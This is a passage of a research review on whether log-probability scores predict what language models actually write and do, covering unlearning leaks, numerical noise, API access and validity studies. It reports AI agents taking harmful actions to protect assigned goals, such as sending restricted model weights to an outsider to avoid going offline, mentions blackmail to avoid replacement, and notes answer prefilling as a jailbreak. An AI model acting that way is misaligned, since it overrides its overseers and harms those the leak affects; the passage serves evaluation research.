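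One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model had to forget. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 1B and sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation. These are the average leak scores, from 0 to 1:

| Model | One answer | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
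| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |

The retrained model in the bottom row never saw the facts, so its 0.622 must come from lucky guesses and generous marking. In a second test, on news articles, one question was about which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the retrained model also gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts. Compared with this control, the scores for GradDiff and NPO show that those methods left knowledge behind, but the score for BLUR-NPO isn't evidence of a leak. Anyone who samples a model hundreds of times to look for bad behaviour needs a similar control, because with enough attempts almost any model will produce something that a judge flags.

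Top-p mattered more than temperature. At a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat as k grew, even at temperature 1, whereas at a top-p of 1.0 it rose with k even at temperature 0.2. This is probably because a top-p of 0.2 leaves only the leading token whenever that token has a probability of 20% or more, which is close to greedy decoding. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that greedy decoding never picks the first token of the forgotten answer, but once sampling picks it, the model gives the rest a high probability. A single unlikely token can therefore account for nearly all of an answer's low probability.

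Leak@k concerns knowledge, and a model that can still recall a fact need not have any tendency to misbehave. The method and its arithmetic still apply to propensities, because in both cases a model can avoid the unwanted answer under greedy decoding and still give it a substantial probability. In later work on unlearning, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*) found the same problem when they tried six methods on three larger models. Ordinary sampling recovered between 4% and 96% of the seemingly forgotten answers to direct questions.

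### Numerical noise

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so Larsen's five greedy runs of each prompt should have produced identical text. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text all five times on 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. The judge, which ran at its default temperature, also added some noise. It gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 Qwen prompts whose five answers were identical.

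Most of this variation probably comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other requests the graphics processor (GPU) is handling. Differences between programs add to the variation. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists the order of summation, the precision of stored intermediate results and how each program combines operations as sources of these differences. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes how two programs that both output 16-bit numbers can disagree because one rounds an intermediate value to 16 bits and the other keeps it at 32.

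Changing the numerical precision can change much of the generated text even when it barely changes the logits. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16, two common ways of storing a number in 16 bits. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and the task, though the typical error in a logit was about 0.026. An error that small changes the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied, and in one test 30 of the 59 outputs that diverged did so at an exact tie in BF16. After one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too without changing the outcome. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but the programs' test results matched in 97.6% of cases.

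Noise of this size hardly matters for a likelihood score on one token. If the errors in two logits are independent, an error of 0.026 in each produces an error of about 0.037 in the margin. A small error δ in the margin changes a probability p by roughly p(1 − p)δ, so a probability of 50% moves by 0.9 percentage points and the 1.8% in the forced choice moves by 0.07 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on four models and several kinds of GPU, with large variations for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller ones near 0 and 1. A tiny probability is still off by about 4% of its value, but this error is much smaller than the effect of temperature.

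Long answers need more care because the errors add up. If each of 60 tokens has an error of 0.03 in its log-probability, the probability of the whole answer is off by a factor of about 1.3 when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 6 when they all point the same way. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared the log-probabilities that two programs running the same model gave to whole responses. The gap grew with the length of the response and was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in probability between two programs was small, but that it reached 1.0 for a few tokens, which means one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. A single such token would make the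 score of any answer that contained it unreliable.

People who have a model's weights can deal with most of this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the results of greedy decoding varied with the type and number of GPUs, and recommends 32-bit arithmetic. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) modified low-level code so that two programs produced exactly the same probability for every token.

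### Who can read the probabilities

Outside evaluators of commercial models depend on what the company's interface returns. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities, but only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. These endpoints included those for the GPT-4.1 series, all available xAI models and many open-weight models.

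Access to newer models has been worse. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI has not offered log-probabilities for its reasoning models, beginning with the first, o1-preview. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, however, a user reported in January 2026 that those two models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, though only an empty list when the user also required a structured output format. Scores from a model with its reasoning off may not describe the product most people use. When Domingues and colleagues requested log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, their requests were rejected altogether.

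Access to log-probabilities has also changed across Google's models. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) obtained them for Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, because the ordinary Gemini interface did not supply them. In a later post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither interface supplied them for those two models, although both still did for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of this evidence comes from users' posts, and companies can change their interfaces at any time.

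Providers can also change the model behind an interface. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated around a steady average. By averaging repeated readings, they could detect changes to a model as small as one step of fine-tuning. They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and, at one provider, Fireworks, detected likely changes 2.2 times a year per endpoint. Anyone reporting a score from a commercial interface should therefore give the date and preferably take several readings.

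A list of the 20 highest log-probabilities is useful mainly for forced-choice questions, and even then the unwanted letter may not be on the list. If it isn't, its probability is at most that of the last token listed. If that token has a probability of one in 10,000, a product that answers ten million such questions at temperature 1 could still choose the unwanted letter up to about 1,000 times.

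## Whether scored answers match the answers models write

If a likelihood score and a behaviour rate measure the same tendency, they should agree. Measurement researchers call this agreement convergent validity and use it to check a new, easier-to-run test against an established one. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, pair it with ecological validity, the extent to which an artificial test reflects real use.

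Many evaluations assume that scored answers match the ones models write. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, picks each open model's answer by comparing the log-likelihoods of three options, but uses generated text for closed models because their probabilities aren't available. A ranking that includes both groups is only fair if the two methods give the same results. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measures a model's beliefs by which of six supplied replies has the highest average log-probability per token, without generating any text. Most tests of the assumption cover single written answers, which should be easier to predict than an agent's later tool calls.

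### First tokens and written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six instruction-tuned models (trained to follow users' requests) 414 survey questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. The scored answer was the option letter with the highest first-token probability. For the written answer, they let the model respond under greedy decoding and used a trained classifier to identify which option, if any, it had chosen. The scored and written answers differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B. They differed less often for larger Llama 2 models, and the rate for Llama 2 70B was 13.3%.

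Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half of the survey questions. Because the first-token method compares only the option letters, it can record an answer even when the model writes a refusal.

Scored and written answers also often differed when the model didn't refuse. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, although the model's written answers were spread much more evenly over the options.

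Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens. For one version of Mistral 7B, the two accuracies were almost the same, at 53.6% and 53.2%, but the two methods gave different answers on 10.2% of questions.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) later found larger gaps for some models in *Look at the Text*. Gemma 7B's first-token answer did not match its written answer on 56.8% of MMLU questions, and its accuracy was 50.8% from written answers but only 30.2% from first tokens. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so they tried reading the third token instead, but this helped only slightly. For the models with high mismatch, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the options were reordered.

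*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token can misrepresent a model's answer. The model may start with a word that isn't an option, or with an option's letter used in another sense, as in "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy is to begin the model's answer with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the probabilities after that. This raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points across eight models, often to the level of open-ended generation. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%.

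This is good evidence that the format caused many of the errors on knowledge questions. But supplying the start of an answer is also a known attack in AI safety, because it can get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. On a sensitive question, it may therefore remove the refusal the evaluator wanted to measure.

The remedy also did little for political surveys. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open models predict how particular people would answer, using eight methods and 32 million simulated responses. They presented the options as letters or as full text, in the original or reverse order, and checked whether each method gave the same answer every time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, these are the results for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters:

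| Method | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First-token probabilities with only valid options allowed | 0.53 |
| Generated answer restricted to the valid options | 0.74 |
| Free answer, then classified by the same model | 0.76 |

The results show that a first-token score can depend heavily on how the evaluator lays out the options. They aren't about the models' own opinions, because the models were imitating other people.

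In newer models the first token may contain even less information about the rest of the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to school maths problems with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. The base version of Gemma 4 31B, which has no instruction tuning, solved 70% of the problems when it started with its most probable token and 55% when it started with the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version gave its most probable token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about one in three million, but its accuracy was nearly the same with either, so these probabilities contained very little information about whether the answer would be right.

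### Whole benchmarks and single answers

Someone choosing between models, or tracking one through training, may not need likelihood scores and generated answers to agree on every question. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) tested whether likelihood scores, which take less compute, could replace generated answers for these purposes. They used eight base models with up to 7 billion parameters, saved at several points in training. They scored each task by the log-likelihood of the correct answer alone and, separately, by the share of questions on which the correct answer had a higher length-normalised likelihood than some wrong ones.

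Comparing the likelihood of the correct answer with that of wrong answers ranked the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, in almost the same order as their generated answers did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The likelihood of the correct answer alone ranked them in nearly the reverse order (−0.90), because it fell during training while the generated answers improved. On maths problems, the likelihood of the correct answer had an average correlation of 0.81 with generated performance over the course of training when the answer included its reasoning steps, but 0.13 when it was only the final number.

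These results favour comparing the log-probabilities of two answers over using the log-probability of one. But they concern ability, so paired margins still need to be tested in models fine-tuned to misbehave. Averages can also correlate highly even when scored and written answers disagree on many individual questions, as with Mistral 7B on MMLU. An evaluator who wants to know which prompts produce bad behaviour needs the two to agree on each prompt.

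### The misgendering study

Subramonian and colleagues tested agreement at that level for one unwanted behaviour, misgendering. In their main measure, a model misgenders someone when it uses a pronoun other than the one the prompt gives for that person. They tested six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families on "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun.

Three datasets already existed for this purpose, but each suited only one kind of evaluation. MISGENDERED and RUFF consist of templates with a blank. One MISGENDERED template gives Reise's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs, describes Reise as very stoic, and continues with "___ rarely showed any emotion." RUFF uses occupations such as "the accountant" instead of names, and shows the right pronoun in use without declaring it. TANGO instead has prompts that introduce a person, and the model continues the text.

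To compare the methods fairly, Subramonian and colleagues converted each dataset so that they could use it both to score answers and to generate text. They turned templates into writing prompts either by cutting them off just before the blank or by filling the blank correctly and letting the model continue from the end. For TANGO, they shortened the model's generated text so that it contained one pronoun, and made that pronoun the blank.

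The scored answer was whichever of the four pronouns made the whole text most probable, adjusted for length. The generated answer was the first pronoun in a 50-token sample from the model. A sample with no pronoun counted as correct.

The two methods gave different verdicts on 20.2% of instances overall, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". Subramonian and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the verdicts for each model and pronoun, which gives 24 values each for RUFF and TANGO and 23 for MISGENDERED, where one could not be computed. The range of these values was very different for the three datasets:

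| Dataset | Text that the models scored | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | Templates with names | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| RUFF | Templates with occupations | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| TANGO | The model's own generations | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The figures for the two template datasets are for prompts cut off before the blank. Continuing from a completed template gave similarly low correlations.

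### How methods can agree often and still not correlate

An agreement rate of about 80% sounds decent, and it is hard to square with a correlation near zero until one looks at how rare the errors are. Take 1,000 invented prompts. The likelihood score marks 950 as correct, the generated text is correct on 900, and neither verdict has anything to do with the other:

| | Generated text correct | Generated text misgenders |
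|---|---|---|
| Score correct | 855 | 95 |
| Score misgenders | 45 | 5 |

The methods agree on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, or 86%. But the generated text misgenders the person on 10% of the prompts that the score marks as correct (95 of 950) and on 10% of those it marks as wrong (5 of 50). Knowing the score doesn't help at all to predict the behaviour. The correlation for two yes-or-no measures, known as the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

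(both correct × both wrong − product of the two disagreements) ÷ √(product of the row and column totals).

Here the numerator is 855 × 5 − 95 × 45 = 0, so the correlation is zero. In the study, Mixtral 8x22B preferred the right pronoun on every MISGENDERED template with "xe", so its score did not vary and the correlation was undefined.

Serious misbehaviour is usually much rarer than one answer in ten, which makes raw agreement even less informative. If a model deceives users in 1% of its answers, a score that marks every prompt as safe will agree with the judge 99% of the time.

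A correlation near zero is limited evidence against using likelihoods. Subramonian and colleagues compared each score with only one sampled text. If a model has the same 10% chance of misgendering on every prompt, the texts that misgender are random, and no score could predict which ones they will be. They also reduced each likelihood comparison to right or wrong, which discards how strongly the model preferred one option. The near-zero correlations show that these right-or-wrong scores didn't predict single outputs. A score that kept the probabilities might have better predicted the average rate of misgendering over many samples.

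The higher correlations on TANGO are partly a product of the design, because the blank came from the same generated text that was judged. A model that has written "she" in a sentence will often also give "she" the highest probability when the pronoun is blanked out. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of results are not independent. They also had to discard texts without a pronoun, because those had nothing to turn into a blank, and this removed one source of disagreement.

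### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the templates. The score depends on the words after the blank, which the evaluator wrote, but a model generating text produces the pronoun before those words exist. If the model would never have written that Reise "rarely showed any emotion", its scores for that sentence may have little bearing on what it would write. Subramonian and colleagues think their models were unlikely to generate the templates in MISGENDERED and RUFF, and see this as a threat to the validity of both datasets.

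Sampling adds more disagreement, because it doesn't always pick the most probable pronoun. When the next word is a pronoun, their analysis gives the chance of a disagreement as

1 − P(preferred pronoun) ÷ (sum of P over all four pronouns).

Suppose the right pronoun is "they", and the model gives "they" a probability of 0.3, "he" 0.2, "she" 0.1 and "xe" almost nothing. If the rest of the sentence makes no difference, "they" always scores highest, so the scoring records no misgendering. But "they" has only half of the pronouns' total probability, so half of the samples that begin with a pronoun will misgender the person. EMERGE's counts of misaligned preferences lose information in the same way.

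In that example, the remaining 0.4 goes to other words, such as the person's name. Subramonian and colleagues read 2,400 generated texts and found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or occupation. Llama 70B did this especially often for people who use "xe". The likelihood score misses this avoidance because it compares only a fixed list of four pronouns, and the automatic check on generated text counts it as correct.

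The reading also revealed faults in that automatic check. It missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text, and it sometimes counted a pronoun that referred to someone else as an error. Some models called a person whose stated pronouns were he/him "a girl", which neither method counts. Strictly, convergent validity means agreement with a measure already known to be valid, and the check on generated text was not such a measure either, so some of the 20.2% disagreement may come from errors in the check rather than in the likelihoods.

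### A steadier score

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, were more favourable to likelihoods, concluding that evaluation by generation is noisier. They tested whether giving models a persona, such as a woman or a refugee, changed the models' accuracy on 18 MMLU subjects with 100 questions each. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared answer letters generated at temperature 0.1 with letters chosen by log-likelihood. The average standard deviation of the accuracies was 2.0 percentage points for generated answers and 1.3 for scored ones.

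A steady score can still be invalid, since a measure that the persona didn't affect at all would be perfectly steady and would never detect bias. The comparison also covers only one model and one benchmark. It compares accuracy by subject, so it doesn't show how often the two methods gave the same letter for the same question.

The choice of task mattered far more than the choice between scoring and generating. Sorokovikova and colleagues made 720 comparisons between personas on MMLU, using answers generated by four other models. Only five were significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. When they asked the same models what salary a job applicant should request, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, and in many cases the models suggested lower salaries for women than for men. Measuring the MMLU answers more precisely would probably not have revealed this bias, because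 it appeared in salary advice and hardly at all in exam answers.

### Whether the prompt is to blame

Defenders of likelihoods can argue that they measure what a model has learned better than its written answers do, and that the two differ because the questions are awkward. Hu and Levy (2023) made the best-known case for this view in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using tests of models' knowledge of language. To test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, researchers can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Alternatively, they can quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. This second test also requires the model to understand a question about language and report an answer.

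Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with answers to questions, using six models on four tasks that ranged from predicting a word to judging grammar. Direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The further a task and its wording were from plain next-word prediction, the weaker the correlation between the two measures. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar can't prove that a model hasn't learned the rule. They suggest that string probabilities might correspond to competence, the linguist's term for underlying knowledge, while responses to prompts might correspond to performance. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they cite, rejects this distinction for language models and argues that the models' behaviour directly reflects their competence.

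Hu and Levy read probabilities in both conditions, however, so their experiment did not compare likelihoods with written answers. When they asked whether a sentence was good English, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" without having the model write an answer. Their result is about which text to give the model. A forced-choice question about whether to deceive a client is like their prompted questions, even if the evaluator reads the answer from the logits. Their findings therefore don't support trusting the probabilities of its answer letters over what the model writes.

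Evidence is mixed on the broader claim that likelihoods reveal more of what a model knows. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) found that scores computed from logits ranked scientific hypotheses better than asking a model to judge them. Cappelletti and colleagues' gains from supplying an opening also suggest that format was keeping models from showing what they knew. But on MMLU, the written answers of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B were considerably more accurate than their first-token scores. Hu and Levy tested no chat models and gave no worked examples in their prompts, so their results may not apply to the systems people now use.

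A model's written answers can understate its knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) analysed 128 cases in which Qwen3.5-9B Instruct began a wrong answer under greedy decoding, even though it gave the opening of the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. Someone testing knowledge could reasonably give the model some credit in these cases.

The argument is much weaker for propensities, because the aim is to measure what the model writes, rather than to use its writing as an imperfect sign of what it knows. If a model gives the opening of a deceptive answer a probability of 0.2, about a fifth of its samples at temperature 1 will start with that opening, but someone still has to read the rest of each answer to tell whether it is deceptive.

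## From the probability of a choice to the rate of an action

In the previous section's comparisons, models answered with a single letter or a piece of writing. Agents also send emails and change settings, and an agent may take a harmful action more or less often than its questionnaire answers suggest. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests one model on the same dilemmas in eight forms, from a question answered with one letter to a mailbox that the model has to search.

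The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Jaipersaud and Creager call each dilemma a goal-harm conflict. The prompt gives the model a goal, and the model can either do something harmful to preserve the goal or refuse and lose it. Some well-known safety tests have the same structure, including one in which models blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. Jaipersaud and Creager combined 14 goals with 18 harms to get 252 conflicts. In one, the goal is to avoid ten minutes offline, and the harm is sending proprietary model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an unauthorised outsider. This conflict makes a good running example because they published results for it in every form.

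### The logit view and the sampling view

Jaipersaud and Creager use the term "logit view" for a forced choice scored by its logit margin. The prompt describes the conflict in a few lines and offers two lettered options, to perform the action or to refuse. The researchers averaged the results over five wordings of the question and both orders of the options. For the weights conflict, the letter for the harmful action had an average probability of 0.84.

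In the sampling view, the model responds in words or with tool calls, and a judge sorts the responses into three groups. A response is harmful if the model does the harm to preserve the goal, a refusal if the model declines and accepts the loss, and unresolved if the model does neither, for example by passing the matter to a person or taking a harmless alternative.

The margins in the logit view varied with the stakes in a fairly orderly way. Jaipersaud and Creager separately asked the model which of two losses was worse and which of two harms was more severe, and used the answers to place every goal and every harm on a scale. A weighted sum of the two positions explained 56% of the variation in margins on conflicts left out of the fit. Adding an interaction between goal and harm improved this only slightly. The one-letter answers were therefore not arbitrary, so it is reasonable to ask whether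 they predict actions.

### Why a harmful-action rate can be low

Let H, R and U be the probabilities of a harmful response, a refusal and an unresolved response, which add up to 1. As long as H + R is above zero,

H = (H + R) × H ÷ (H + R),

which in words is

harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a resolution × share of those that are harmful.

The algebra separates two very different reasons for a low rate of harmful actions. Suppose one agent always resolves the conflict and refuses 98% of the time, while another resolves it in only 4% of runs and does the harm in half of those. Both do the harm in 2% of runs, but the second could become far more dangerous just by getting better at finishing tasks.

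A forced choice offers only the harmful option and the refusal, so every answer is resolved by design. A likelihood score read from the answer letters can therefore estimate only the harmful share among resolved runs, not how often an agent reaches a decision.

### From a letter to a tool call

Jaipersaud and Creager ran a two-stage test to link the letter to an action. The model first answered the forced choice with a letter. They kept that letter in the transcript and sent a second message telling the model to act, with one tool to carry out the harm and another to decline. They also told the model that it could reconsider.

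Let w be the probability that the model picks the harmful letter, q₁ the probability of a harmful tool call after the harmful letter, and q₀ the probability of a harmful tool call after the refusing letter. A harmful action can come about in two ways that exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

action rate = (1 − w) × q₀ + w × q₁ = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) × w.

The logits supply w directly. Estimating q₀ and q₁ takes sampling, and a letter with a probability of one in a thousand would hardly ever come up by itself. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore inserted each letter into the transcript in turn and sampled what followed. After the refusing letter, 71 of 2,520 tool calls were harmful. After the harmful letter, 2,483 of 2,520 were. Adjusting for the wording and order of the prompts gave q₀ = 0.034 and q₁ = 0.981, so

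action rate ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × w.

For the weights conflict, w is about 0.84. The model picks the refusing letter and then does the harm anyway with a probability of 0.16 × 0.034 ≈ 0.005. It picks the harmful letter and follows through with a probability of 0.84 × 0.981 ≈ 0.824. The predicted action rate is 0.83. In 30 runs where the model sampled its own letter, it picked the harmful one 24 times, and the tool call matched the letter every time, for an actual rate of 0.80. (The experiment sampled letters at a temperature of 0.7. If all ten versions of the prompt had the same margin, this would raise w to 0.91 and the prediction to 0.90, which 24 out of 30 is also too small a sample to rule out.)

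The same two constants worked for nearly all the conflicts. On held-out conflicts, they reduced the log loss (a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened) by 0.592 per response compared with predicting one fixed rate. Letting the constants vary with the margin and the kind of goal and harm reduced it by only another 0.013.

This is a near-perfect prediction of the next tool call, but the test made it easy. The model had already chosen a letter in the transcript, and each tool corresponded to one of the two letters, so it only had to be consistent with its answer. An agent at work has usually not answered a multiple-choice question about its dilemma just before acting. The prompt also described everything as a fictional sandbox. In 197 of the 252 conflicts, the results were close to 0 or 1, where prediction is easiest. Jaipersaud and Creager also tested only one model, which reasons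 before answering only if the prompt asks it to.

Even if w is one in a million, the formula predicts an action rate of 3.4%, nearly all of it from runs in which the model refuses and then does the harm. The true q₀ may be much lower in conflicts where the model is almost certain to refuse, but 30 runs per conflict are too few to tell, because a conflict with a true rate of 3.4% would produce no harmful actions about a third of the time. So even in this favourable set-up, a tiny probability for the harmful letter doesn't establish that the harmful action is equally rare.

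### The same conflict in a fuller setting

Jaipersaud and Creager next wrote 94 of the conflicts as short workplace scenarios, without the earlier question. They asked the model for a letter, a sentence describing its next action, or a single tool call. They also built three mailbox versions. In the easiest, the messages are already open and a note identifies the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. The second leaves out the note, so the model must work out the action itself. In the hardest, all the messages are unopened, so the model must also find the facts. The last column shows the weights conflict.

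| Form of the test | Share resolved | Harmful share of resolved | Harmful-action rate | Weights conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, forced choice | 1 (by design) | 0.375 | 0.375 | probability below 0.001 |
| Scenario, free text | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 10 of 10 harmful |
| Scenario, one tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 | 10 of 10 harmful |
| Mailbox, action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 | 10 of 20 harmful |
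| Mailbox, messages open | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 | 7 of 20 harmful |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 | 1 of 20 harmful |

Adding the scenario moved the forced-choice margins a long way towards refusal. The fitted line was

margin in the scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin in the short prompt,

so a conflict on which the model was evenly split in the short prompt had odds of about 1 to 1,900 in favour of the harm in the scenario. The order of the conflicts changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The short prompt could therefore help an evaluator decide which conflicts to test more thoroughly, but it would be a poor guide to how often the model does the harm.

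Changing the response from a written sentence to a tool call had the opposite effect. With the scenario fixed, the harmful-action rate rose from 0.478 to 0.738. Tool calls resolved the conflict slightly less often than sentences did, so the increase came entirely from a higher share of harmful actions among the responses that resolved it.

The starkest case is the weights conflict scenario, where the model gave the harmful letter a probability below 0.001 in all ten versions of the prompt but took the harmful action in all ten of its written answers and all ten of its tool calls. Ten harmful answers out of ten give a 95% confidence interval for the rate that starts at 69%, so the forced-choice probability underestimated the rate by a factor of several hundred.

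One likely reason is that the prompts described the act differently. The forced choice called it transferring proprietary weights to an unauthorised outside party and listed refusal as another option. In free text, the model wrote that it would send "the Orion checkpoint bundle" to the accreditation panel's mailbox. The scenario did state that the bundle contained restricted weights, and the prompt allowed the model to refuse, but no option stated both facts in one sentence. If so, the problem is the supplied answers rather than the use of likelihoods. The model might have given quite a high probability to the sentence it actually wrote, but an evaluator would have had to think of that sentence before measuring its probability.

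### Agents that never reach the decision

The harmful-action rate fell from 0.453 to 0.254 to 0.028 as the model had to discover more for itself. In the runs with the lowest rate, the model refused only about 13% of the time and never resolved the conflict 84% of the time. Running out of turns explains few of these unresolved cases, since only 15 of 1,880 runs reached the limit of 16 tool calls. A model that searched the mailbox more thoroughly would resolve more conflicts. If the harmful share of resolved conflicts stayed at 0.176, its harmful-action rate could approach 18% even if its preferences stayed the same.

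That projection is rough because the harmful share could change too. Jaipersaud and Creager found that the fall in the share of resolved runs held up when they allowed for a different choice of goals and harms, but that the fall in the harmful share might not hold up. The labels are also somewhat noisy. One author checked 30 runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 25 of them, but on only six of the ten in which the messages were open and no note named the action.

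Newer agents can also have low harm rates because they don't finish their tasks. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. Each task looks harmless on any one screen, and the agent can recognize the harm only by combining information from several screens. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking, the client's record says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another page says the tub is at 40 °C. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, set to high reasoning effort, took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it looped until it reached the step limit.

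To detect this, Zhou and colleagues gave every task a harmless version, such as the same booking with the tub at 32 °C. At low effort, GPT-6.1-sol completed 83.6% of the harmless versions and did the harm in 3.6% of the harmful tasks. That gap is much better evidence of caution than the 0.2%. Harmless versions are easy to add to any test of an agent, and they would have shown how much of the 84% in the mailbox was a failure to do the work.

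### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long reasoning text before they answer. The answer then depends on which reasoning the model happens to write, and its probability is a sum over all the possible texts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning).

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives this formula and distinguishes the result from the "non-thinking probability", which is the probability of the answer straight after the prompt. An evaluator can measure the non-thinking probability in one pass by closing the reasoning section while it is still empty. But this measures what the model would answer without reasoning, a mode its users may never see.

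No one can add up the probabilities for all possible reasoning texts, so an evaluator has to sample some. After each text, the evaluator can either sample an answer and count how often it is the unwanted one, or read the probability of the unwanted answer and average these probabilities. Averaging the probabilities removes the randomness that comes from sampling the answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses this method, known as Rao-Blackwellization, to reduce noise when training reasoning models. According to a later survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the variance is never higher than with counting when there is a single correct answer string and only an exact match counts. A forced choice meets these conditions, but a free description of how to deceive a client doesn't.

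A likelihood score loses most of its advantage over counting when the rare event is the reasoning that leads to an answer. In the example of the invented client from the first section, suppose the model blames the software 1% of the time. If every reasoning text leaves that answer with a probability of 0.01, one text is enough to read off the exact rate. But suppose 1% of reasoning texts give the answer a probability of 0.9, and the rest give it 0.001. The rate is still about 1%, but reading probabilities reduces the variance by only about a fifth compared with counting. An evaluator who sampled 100 reasoning texts would have a 37% chance of seeing none that make the answer likely, and would then report a rate of 0.1%, ten times too low.

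### Answers before and after reasoning

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferred options on multiple-choice questions before and after reasoning. The preferred option changed in 25% of cases for ordinary instruction-tuned models (including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and 65% for distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating a stronger model's output. A distilled model's probabilities before reasoning can still be informative. On medical questions, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that the average probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning was 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 after distillation.

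The difficulty of the question matters as well. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at points in their reasoning and read the probabilities of the four answer options. On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, these probabilities predicted the final answer well from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions began close to chance and improved gradually. Reading the answer early works when the model would have given the same answer without reasoning, and an evaluator can't know in advance whether that is true for a new kind of dilemma.

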